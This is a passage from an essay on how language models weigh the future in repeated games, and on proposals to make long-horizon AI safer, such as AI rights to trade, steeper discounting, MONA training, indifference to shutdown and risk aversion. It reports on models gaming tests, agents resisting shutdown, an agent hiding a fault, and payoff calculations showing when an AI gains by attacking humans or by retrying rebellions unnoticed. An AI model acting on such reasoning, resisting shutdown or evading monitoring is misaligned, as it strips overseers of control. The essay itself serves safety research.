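With these payoffs, grim trigger supports cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore did roughly what theory predicts for a player maximizing its points. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the tournament with the lowest continuation probability, where it had died out by the third phase and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places.

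GPT-4o mini's higher rate in the shortest games does not necessarily mean that a short future made it more generous. Its rate was almost the same at 10% and 25%. At 75%, matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so it rarely had a chance to retaliate. It never defected first, but when a partner exploited it and the match went on, it retaliated about five times in six. It also made only 194 choices before it died out.

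Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but it could hardly explain the fall from 77% to 2%. The older models showed a similar contrast. When the chance of a game ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

The models' explanations suggest why they behaved differently. In a sample of about 3,200 explanations, the Gemini models mentioned how long the match might last about 95% of the time and the OpenAI models 76%. In one case, Gemini wrongly calculated that a match with a 75% chance of ending each round would last four rounds on average, and it cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such errors as evidence that the reasoning shaped the choice, although a few examples cannot show that it generally does.

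### Comparisons with people

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models in a version of Dal Bó's experiment, which compared random endings with fixed ones. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often people and models cooperated.

| Ending | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10.3% | 16.2% |
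| Random, with no chance of a second round | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| Exactly two rounds | 10.1% | 21.4% |
| Random, continuation probability 0.5 | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| Exactly four rounds | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| Random, continuation probability 0.75 | 37.6% | 37.8% |

People cooperated more when the continuation probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, but the models did not. The first two rows describe the same game, yet the models cooperated twice as often when their instructions were written for a game that might continue. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models cooperate in response to wording about the future, even when the stated chance of another round is zero.

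Almost all of that difference came from the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 cooperated 37.5% of the time in the one-round version and 100% in the other. o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, cooperated in less than 10% of rounds under every condition. The instructions described each model as an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, so the results may partly reflect how the models imitate a student playing the game.

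Keeping the same partner is another way to create a shadow of the future. In an earlier experiment with people, cooperation averaged 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) gave five small open models 100 rounds under each condition. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both. Gemma 7B's cooperation fell the most, from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing partners, while Phi Mini's rose from 28% to 50%.

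### A long future and a long memory

A very high continuation probability does not guarantee cooperation either. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for 200 rounds, and told them after each round that there was a 99% chance of another. They tested seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. For each family, they compared a base version, trained mainly to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and earn good ratings.

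One game was a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. If everyone did, each received between 1.1 and 2.4 times what it gave up, depending on the version. By the grim-trigger calculation, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.42 at the highest return and 0.91 at the lowest, both well below 0.99. The base models cooperated about 54% of the time at either return. The most fully trained versions cooperated 12% of the time at the highest return and 9% at the lowest.

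Those figures are for models that could see the last forty rounds. Across six games, extending the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 11 percentage points in the most fully trained models, but by only about 1 point in the base models. Although a longer history can support reciprocity, it also keeps old defections visible.

The low rates do not show that these models were impatient. *The Memory Curse* (2026), whose approach Liu and colleagues followed, told models to maximise their total payoff "in the long run rather than only the current-round payoff". The models were therefore instructed to be patient, but they still failed to sustain cooperation. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues found that even when past records were identical, models' choices depended on whether the instructions described a final round or a possible future.

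### When models know the last round

In short games, some models already cooperate at first and defect late. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and told them the number of rounds in each game. In the games that measured cooperation, rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

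Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first of ten rounds and more than 54% of the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth. This resembles the behavior of the selfish player in the model of Kreps and colleagues, who imitates a reciprocating player until the end is near. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round. In the last round, it cooperated 57% of the time, compared with about 10 to 20% for people. The 57% figure probably understates how often it kept cooperating with a cooperative partner, because the newest models in the experiment played against fixed strategies, some of which defect whatever happens. Over whole games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for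 its own sake, but accepts that it may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round.

Other experiments suggest that models often skip this reasoning. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that an instruction-trained model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed. Smaller models behaved the same way in both cases, and none of the models worked backwards from a known last round.

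Such conclusions depend on what the researchers told the models. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89 to 95% in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma. An earlier version stated that the models knew the maximum length, but a check found no information about it in the prompts. The high rates were therefore consistent with ordinary reciprocity in a game of unknown length.

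A model's tendency to cooperate may not carry over to its successor. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) found a similar change in the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. In one version, GPT-5.1 always passed. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, chose to take the larger share from the third turn onwards.

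An agreement with a company's AI system might therefore break down after an upgrade, even if the new model inherits the old one's name and record. But Affonso's figures for the newest models are imprecise, because each model played each opponent only once per game.

### Money now or money later

Experiments on time preference measure patience more directly. In a 2025 experiment, researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000 for a one-year delay, for example, the model gave a payoff a year away half the weight of an immediate one.

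GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do, and fitted a constant discount rate poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models' answers better than smaller ones'. The researchers concluded that larger models give considerable weight to future value. But a hyperbolic curve can still fall steeply at first. With a weight of 1/(1+t) after t years, a payoff loses half its value in one year and 98% in 50. The main analysis also left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

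Language models are often inconsistent in how they weigh the future. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) analysed models' choices between smaller, sooner sums of money and larger, later ones. Most models' willingness to wait did not vary with the delay and the extra money in the way any normal form of discounting would imply.

*Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found that the models were near the patient end of the range. Four of them, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, gave answers that implied a δ above 1, which means valuing a payoff more because it comes later. An agent that really had such a δ would keep putting off its reward, like the owner of the ever-improving wine.

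More patient than people may still mean very impatient by the standards of an agent that could last for centuries. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire that estimates a hyperbolic discount rate k, where a payoff t days away has the weight 1/(1+kt). The models' rates were between a third and an eighth of those of people. Extending the fitted curves well beyond the delays in the questionnaire gives these weights:

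| | k per day | Weight after 1 year | Weight after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.013 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Model with a third of the human rate | 0.0043 | 39% | 1.2% |
| Model with an eighth of the human rate | 0.0016 | 63% | 3.3% |

At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, the weight after 50 years would be 61%. The questionnaire covers delays of up to about six months, so the last column shows how little weight distant outcomes would get if the curves held that far out, not how a model would actually treat them.

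### Steering a model's patience

If a model has a time preference, its operators may be able to change it. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by telling 12 models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", then having them choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller sum sooner. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini came close to the largest shift the test could measure. Some models moved the wrong way, including GPT-4o, which became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

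The highest discount factor on this test was 0.95. If that applied to every four weeks of delay, a payoff would keep about 51% of its value after a year. A top score therefore doesn't show whether an agent cares about the next few months or the next few centuries.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for time preference inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. The researchers recorded these numbers for prompts that led to short-term and long-term choices, then swapped some between prompts to see which changed the answer. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. Time horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters in those layers, and the model turned this information into a choice just before it began its reply.

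The researchers then took a pattern associated with long-term answers and added it to the activations in one layer while the model was running. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger steering made the text worse. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports that a similar pattern, found using questions that did not involve sums of money, also changed a model's advice to a user on whether to take money now or later.

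A model can represent time in detail and still use that information badly. In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were right at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

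### Whose patience is it?

Models learn from human writing, which includes thousands of accounts of people choosing between money now and money later. A model that had learned how people usually answer would produce a hyperbolic curve. In the study by Mazyaki and colleagues, one model's explanation was that it had no preferences of its own and had given the typical human answers to a known experiment. This explanation is plausible, although a model's account of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence.

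Models have also learned a lot about the prisoner's dilemma in training. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents made memorised answers of little use in their tournaments. But the instructions stated how likely the match was to end, so a model could still recognise the game and apply the textbook rule that a short future favours defection. Gao and Raffo disguised the moves as the colours blue and yellow, but the pattern of payoffs was still recognisable.

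This may not matter for some purposes. An agent that has learned to cooperate when the future is long will be a good partner whether or not it cares about the future, as long as it recognises the situation. It would be less predictable on a power grid, where nobody tells it the payoffs or the continuation probability.

Points and dollars may also mean nothing to a model. A student who gives up $20 today for a larger sum later has $20 less to spend now, whereas a model that makes the same choice loses nothing and never has to wait. If a model pursues points in a repeated game only because the instructions say so, its patience may change when the instructions do.

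In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to attach consequences to the points that models earn. They tested some of the newest models in this research, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. Each simulated agent paid 10 credits a round for its computing time and would shut down if its balance fell below zero. In one case, an agent with 9 credits had to choose tasks for itself and for another model with 20. Perrault and Wilder still think it is unclear what models want, or whether playing along with such a scenario predicts behaviour elsewhere. They found that different models cooperated for different reasons, and that changing the description of the task or the agent's role could change their behaviour dramatically.

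They also propose testing whether expected later dealings motivate an agent by varying whether its partner will learn what the agent did, while keeping everything else about the partner the same. If the agent stopped cooperating when the partner wouldn't find out, it had probably been cooperating to secure future benefits. If it continued, it might care about its partner or just have a habit of cooperating.

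### Answers and goals

Even sincere and consistent answers about money would not show how far ahead a model's goals reach when it acts as an agent. A model might advise a user to wait a year for a larger sum because that is good financial advice. The same model, running a software project, might hide a fault that will surface next month so that it can finish today. How far ahead it looks as an agent depends on what it is trying to achieve in the project. None of these experiments tested whether models that chose a later, larger payment also looked further ahead when working as agents.

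The experiments are also very short. A game of 100 or 200 rounds can finish in minutes or hours, and a model can answer a question about a ten-year delay in seconds. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) measures how many minutes models will wait for a reward. No test has followed an agent with the same goal, memory and partners for years. Such a test would be hard to run on commercial models, because newer models have already replaced most of the ones used in these experiments.

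In most of the games, a model can defect against its partner but cannot remove the partner for good and collect the benefits in every later round. Without that choice, the games can't separate the reciprocity and accumulation conjectures, and more cooperation at a higher continuation probability supports only the reciprocity conjecture. McBride and Skaperdas gave students a game in which either player could start a fight, and the winner took everything from then on. This game would be easy to run with language models. If models started more fights as the continuation probability rose, that would be evidence that they respond to the value of a lasting victory, at least when that value is described in points.

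## Proposals for making long horizons safer

In the power-grid example, an agent that discounted at 1% a year did best by seizing its neighbour's half of the grid, a plan worth 445 units, compared with 303 for cooperating. Developers and lawmakers could try to reverse that ranking by making cooperation more valuable to the agent, or by making the agent care less about distant income or less willing to gamble.

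### Rights to trade

Under current law, a developer can delete or retrain an AI system that pursues unwanted goals, and the system has no legal way to profit from behaving well. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this would put people and moderately powerful AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, each side gets 3,000 units if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if they attack each other. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage.

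A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Ordinary contracts avoid this problem. For example, people could sell an AI system computing time in exchange for a vaccine design, and a court could compensate either side if the other failed to deliver. In the model, each deal earns both sides 3 units and leaves them free to make another. Salib described a daily choice between going to war and writing small contracts in the podcast interview *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025).

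They think a bare right against deletion would work less well. It would help the AI only by making people worse off, so the AI would doubt that people would respect it for long.

### How patient a trader has to be

After 1,667 rounds, trade has earned each side 5,001 units, more than a lone attack would bring. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this count and say that including it would in general only add rounds. That is true only of very patient agents. With discounting, n rounds of trade are worth

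3(1−δⁿ)/(1−δ),

which can never exceed 3/(1−δ), however large n is. Trade can therefore match an attack only if 3/(1−δ) ≥ 5,000, which means δ must be at least 0.9994.

| δ per round | Value of trading for ever | Rounds until trade is worth more than 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | never |

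This requirement is stricter when the two sides trade less often. With daily trade, the highest workable discount rate is about 24% a year, which means a payoff loses about 20% of its value for each year of delay. The limit falls to about 3% with weekly trade and 0.06% with yearly trade.

These limits cover every reason for discounting, including the risk that people will delete the AI or withdraw its rights. Suppose a model faces a constant hazard, with an average life of 18 months, and is perfectly patient and entirely self-interested. Daily trade would be worth only about 1,640 units to it, so it would do better to attack. It would need an average life of about four and a half years to prefer trade. Legal protection from deletion would therefore help by lengthening the AI's horizon as well as by making its contracts meaningful.

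An AI might also have reason to attack after 1,667 rounds of trade. The model gives an attacker a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned by trading. If the attacker could keep those earnings, attacking after 1,667 rounds would bring its total to about 10,000, and only the value of future trade would restrain it. As under grim trigger, that value stays the same from round to round unless there is a known last round. An AI with a public retirement date less than 1,667 days away would gain more by attacking than by continuing to trade, even if it did not discount future payoffs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result needs a game without a fixed number of rounds.

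### When conquest keeps paying

The assumption that conquest yields a single payoff of 5,000 is more important. An attacker that captured power stations, mines and data centres could keep using them. If conquest brought 5 units a round for ever, it would be worth 5/(1−δ), while trade would still be worth 3/(1−δ). Conquest would then be worth more at every δ, so no degree of patience would favour trade.

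The two versions give the same value for conquest when δ is 0.999, because 5/(1−0.999) is 5,000. As δ rises further, only the stream becomes more valuable. As with the power grid, a one-off loss from war would deter only the less patient agents. If an agent lost 5,000 units by attacking, it would trade unless δ was above 0.9996.

Salib and Goldstein would reply that war only captures existing wealth, while trade creates more. Trade can protect people in the long run only if human work remains valuable to AI systems, perhaps even after those systems can do every job better than people.

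Their argument rests on comparative advantage. They imagine a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers, because controlling robots would take computing power away from the search. It could pay them with something it could easily provide, such as a vaccine formula.

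This works only if the AI is short of something that people don't need, such as advanced computer chips. People do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They also note that an AI can copy itself, so unlike the lawyer, it would not be short of time.

Comparative advantage shows only that an AI can gain more by trading with people than by ignoring them. To prefer peace, a patient AI must also gain more from people's work than from the land, power and materials they use. In the example, trade has to bring more than 5 units a round, or conquest less than 3.

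The evidence on whether trade promotes peace among humans is encouraging, but it comes from situations where neither side could expect to replace the other's labour with machines. A 1999 review that Salib and Goldstein cite found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace parties.

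### Trust and growing strength

Even when trade is worth more than a lone attack, an AI that expects people to attack does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 units instead of nothing. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a more patient AI needs less trust to cooperate. With daily trade and a discount rate of 5% a year, trade is worth about 22,400 units, so the AI should choose it if it thinks there is at least a 6% chance that people will trade rather than attack immediately. If δ is only 0.9995 a round, that threshold rises to 50%. Granting AI systems rights early, while people could still dominate them, might therefore build trust, because people would be giving something up.

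Rights could also make an AI more dangerous. It could use its property to buy weapons, political influence or computing power, and a patient AI could save more than people do. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights might delay a conflict and make it worse for humanity. They think the risk is worth taking because, in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway. That argument is weaker for systems that developers could still control by other means.

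They would tie rights to duties, such as bans on unsupervised self-improvement and on buying weapons, with penalties based on how much a violation helped the AI escape control. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if people were about to lose a war. This would deter a very patient AI only if the damage lasted. If the AI could rebuild the factories in ten years and discounted the future at 0.1% a year, the delay would reduce the value of its victory by just 1%.

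*From Conflict to Coexistence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the initial model has only two unified players, humanity and one AI, each with two choices. Real AI systems might trade with some people and fight others. A company that profits from owning an AI would also have reason to oppose giving it rights, even if those rights would make humanity as a whole safer.

### Steeper discounting

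If patience makes conquest attractive, developers could build less patient systems. Contributors to early online forums about AI debated this idea. Supporters argued that a system with a high discount rate would spend its income instead of investing it, and would keep needing to trade with people. They thought systems with low discount rates would eventually own almost everything. Opponents replied that power mattered more than patience, since a superior machine could immediately take what it wanted. They also argued that developers should give machines the right goals instead of controlling them through markets.

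They also disagreed about whether such a limit would last. An agent with a constant discount rate has no reason to make itself more patient, because it would get fewer of the early results it cares about. But a hyperbolic discounter might change itself. Suppose it gives a payoff t years away the weight 1/(1+t), and can have 2 units in ten years or 3 in eleven. Today it prefers to wait for the 3 units, which are worth 0.25 against 0.18. In ten years it will prefer the 2 units, because the 3 will then be worth only 1.5. It therefore has a reason to alter itself now so that it keeps to its plan. Competition also threatens the limit, because people might replace a short-sighted system with one that planned better.

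Very steep discounting would remove the motive to keep agreements along with the motive to attack late. In the power grid example, an agent cheats if its discount rate is above 100% a year and seizes the other half if the rate is below about 3.4%. A designer could aim for a rate in between, such as 10%, but the safe range depends on how much the agent would lose by attacking. If it would lose 10 units instead of 60, the range would shrink to between 25% and 100%, and at 4 units it would disappear. A designer who did not know how large this loss would be in future could not choose a safe rate with confidence.

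A shorter horizon also makes an agent a worse caretaker. At a discount rate of 10%, preventing a loss of 1,000 units in 50 years is worth only 8.5 units today. An agent with that rate would refuse to spend 10 units repairing a dam, even if the repair were certain to prevent the loss.

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. They doubted that anyone could test such agents both safely and informatively, since an agent that recognised a test could behave well until the test was over. A ban would address long-delayed defection by keeping the most dangerous agents from being built, but it would also rule out useful long-term planners. Regulators would need to know how far ahead a system planned, which current tests of patience do not reliably show.

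### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Developers may be able to keep some of the benefits of long-term planning without rewarding a system for its own long-term schemes. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the reward for each step alone, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. An overseer, a person or another program, adds to that reward based on how useful the step seems for the future. The overseer must judge the step without seeing what it later leads to.

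Suppose a grid agent can either do maintenance, for a reward of 1, or tamper with a meter, for no reward. Tampering would let it collect 5 at the next step instead of 1. Ordinary training without discounting favours tampering, because 0 + 5 is more than 1 + 1. Under MONA, training compares only the first step's rewards, 1 and 0, so it favours maintenance, and the overseer can add to the reward for maintenance. An agent trained this way can still learn a long plan if the overseer understands why each step is useful.

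Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were trivially easy to pass, which earned it a high measured reward, but its programs did poorly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs.

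MONA can discourage good plans when the overseer doesn't recognise them as good. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems because they think the danger it addresses is still limited.

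MONA also leaves some dangers in place. An agent can still deceive the overseer in a single step, and it may pursue distant goals that it acquired elsewhere in training. Whether the agent keeps agreements depends on the overseer's foresight. If the overseer approves of honouring a deal because the partner will return the favour next year, the agent can learn to honour the deal without caring about next year.

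### Indifference to shutdown

A patient agent has a particular reason to resist shutdown, since it would lose all later payoffs. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems about this problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that they show agents meeting seemingly modest conditions will often try to control whether someone presses their off-switch, even when they must give something up to do so. Patience is one of the useful properties that can strengthen this incentive.

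Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It would prefer a century of good service to a century of poor service, but would have no preference between a year and a century. Such an agent could plan for the year 2300 in case it was still running then, but it would not make sacrifices to keep itself running until then.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in simple grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press buttons that postponed the end of the game. The training reward shrank if an agent kept choosing games of the same length. The agents learned to choose among the available lengths almost at random, while collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

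These preferences remove one motive for attack but leave others. Seizing a neighbour's grid could still give the agent more electricity to sell over the next ten years, whether or not it expected to run for longer. The threat of shutdown would also no longer deter the agent. A partner could still deter it by threatening to stop trading, because losing that trade would leave the agent worse off however long it ran.

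*The Law of Stop* reports that Vincent Conitzer has suggested a more extreme design, an agent whose main goal is for people to switch it off. Such an agent would have no use for power that lasts for centuries. But it might misbehave to provoke a shutdown, and the prospect of future dealings would not help keep it honest.

### Making an agent dislike gambles

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes leaving an agent's horizon alone and changing its attitude to risk. Developers would train AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. The proposed utility function is

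u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income, and α measures its aversion to risk. If α is 0.01, the first $100 is worth 0.63 and the next $100 adds only 0.23. No amount of wealth is worth more than 1.

Suppose such an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the world and would end up with nothing if it failed. The expected utility of rebelling is 0.5, however rich a victory would make it. If it cooperates, people promise it x dollars, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. Cooperation is better if

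0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which means that x must be above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. With the same chances, an AI that was neutral about risk would demand at least 98% of everything it could gain from a takeover.

The same calculation gives the smallest payment that would work in other cases:

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
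| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 90% | 95% | $294 |
| 99% | 95% | no payment is enough |

This changes how patience affects the choice between trade and conquest. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an income of $3 a day is worth about $22,400 today and $5 a day about $37,400. An ordinary patient agent would prefer the larger income, but this AI values both at almost exactly 1. It would choose whichever income it was more likely to receive, and greater patience would not change that choice.

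A patient AI would be cheaper to employ because it would give more weight to future wages. *Risk-Averse AIs* puts the necessary wage at about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts at 10% a year, and at a tenth of a cent if it discounts at 0.1%. People could also delay payment until they had checked the AI's work. A five-year delay would raise the required payment from $394 to $633 at the higher discount rate and hardly change it at the lower one.

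### Where risk aversion could fail

The last row of the table shows the main limit. A risk-averse AI rebels when it is more confident of winning than of being paid, so one that lives indefinitely could collect wages until its chances were good enough, and then attack. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends making deals with weaker systems first, such as paying them to reveal their goals or to help align stronger ones.

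The calculation also assumes that the AI would lose everything if a rebellion failed. If it could fail unnoticed and try again, a 1% chance of success per attempt would give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Good monitoring would still be essential for an agent with unlimited time.

Repeated gambles can also weaken other kinds of risk aversion. An agent offered a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 might refuse one toss but accept a hundred, since the expected gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing money overall is less than 1 in 2,000. Thousands of copies of an AI might likewise agree that each should gamble, because together they would almost certainly gain.

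The proposed utility function does not have this weakness. With α at 0.01, one toss multiplies the expected value of e^(−αw) by ½(e^(−2) + e), or about 1.43. Utility is 1 minus this quantity, so the toss makes the agent worse off. A hundred independent tosses multiply the quantity by 1.43 a hundred times, which is far worse, so the agent refuses the whole series too. Its wealth does not affect either decision. But a real AI would only approximate this function, so its behaviour over many gambles might be less consistent.

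Refusing a hundred such bets would be bad for business, but an employer could design an AI's pay to encourage it to take worthwhile risks with the employer's money. Hedge funds do this with cautious traders.

Too much risk aversion would cause other problems. If α were 1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. Strong risk aversion also gives great weight to disasters, so an AI that cared only about human welfare might reject a very beneficial plan because of a tiny risk of a terrible future. It might even try to end humanity to rule out something worse. For this reason, *Risk-Averse AIs* advises against combining this utility function with the goal of maximising welfare.

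Training might also fail to produce the intended attitude. Developers could offer an AI real choices, such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, and reward the cautious answer, but they could not safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. In early experiments with language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. But those models were answering questions about gambles. An AI with ambitious long-term goals could give cautious answers throughout training and still gamble when it had a real opportunity.
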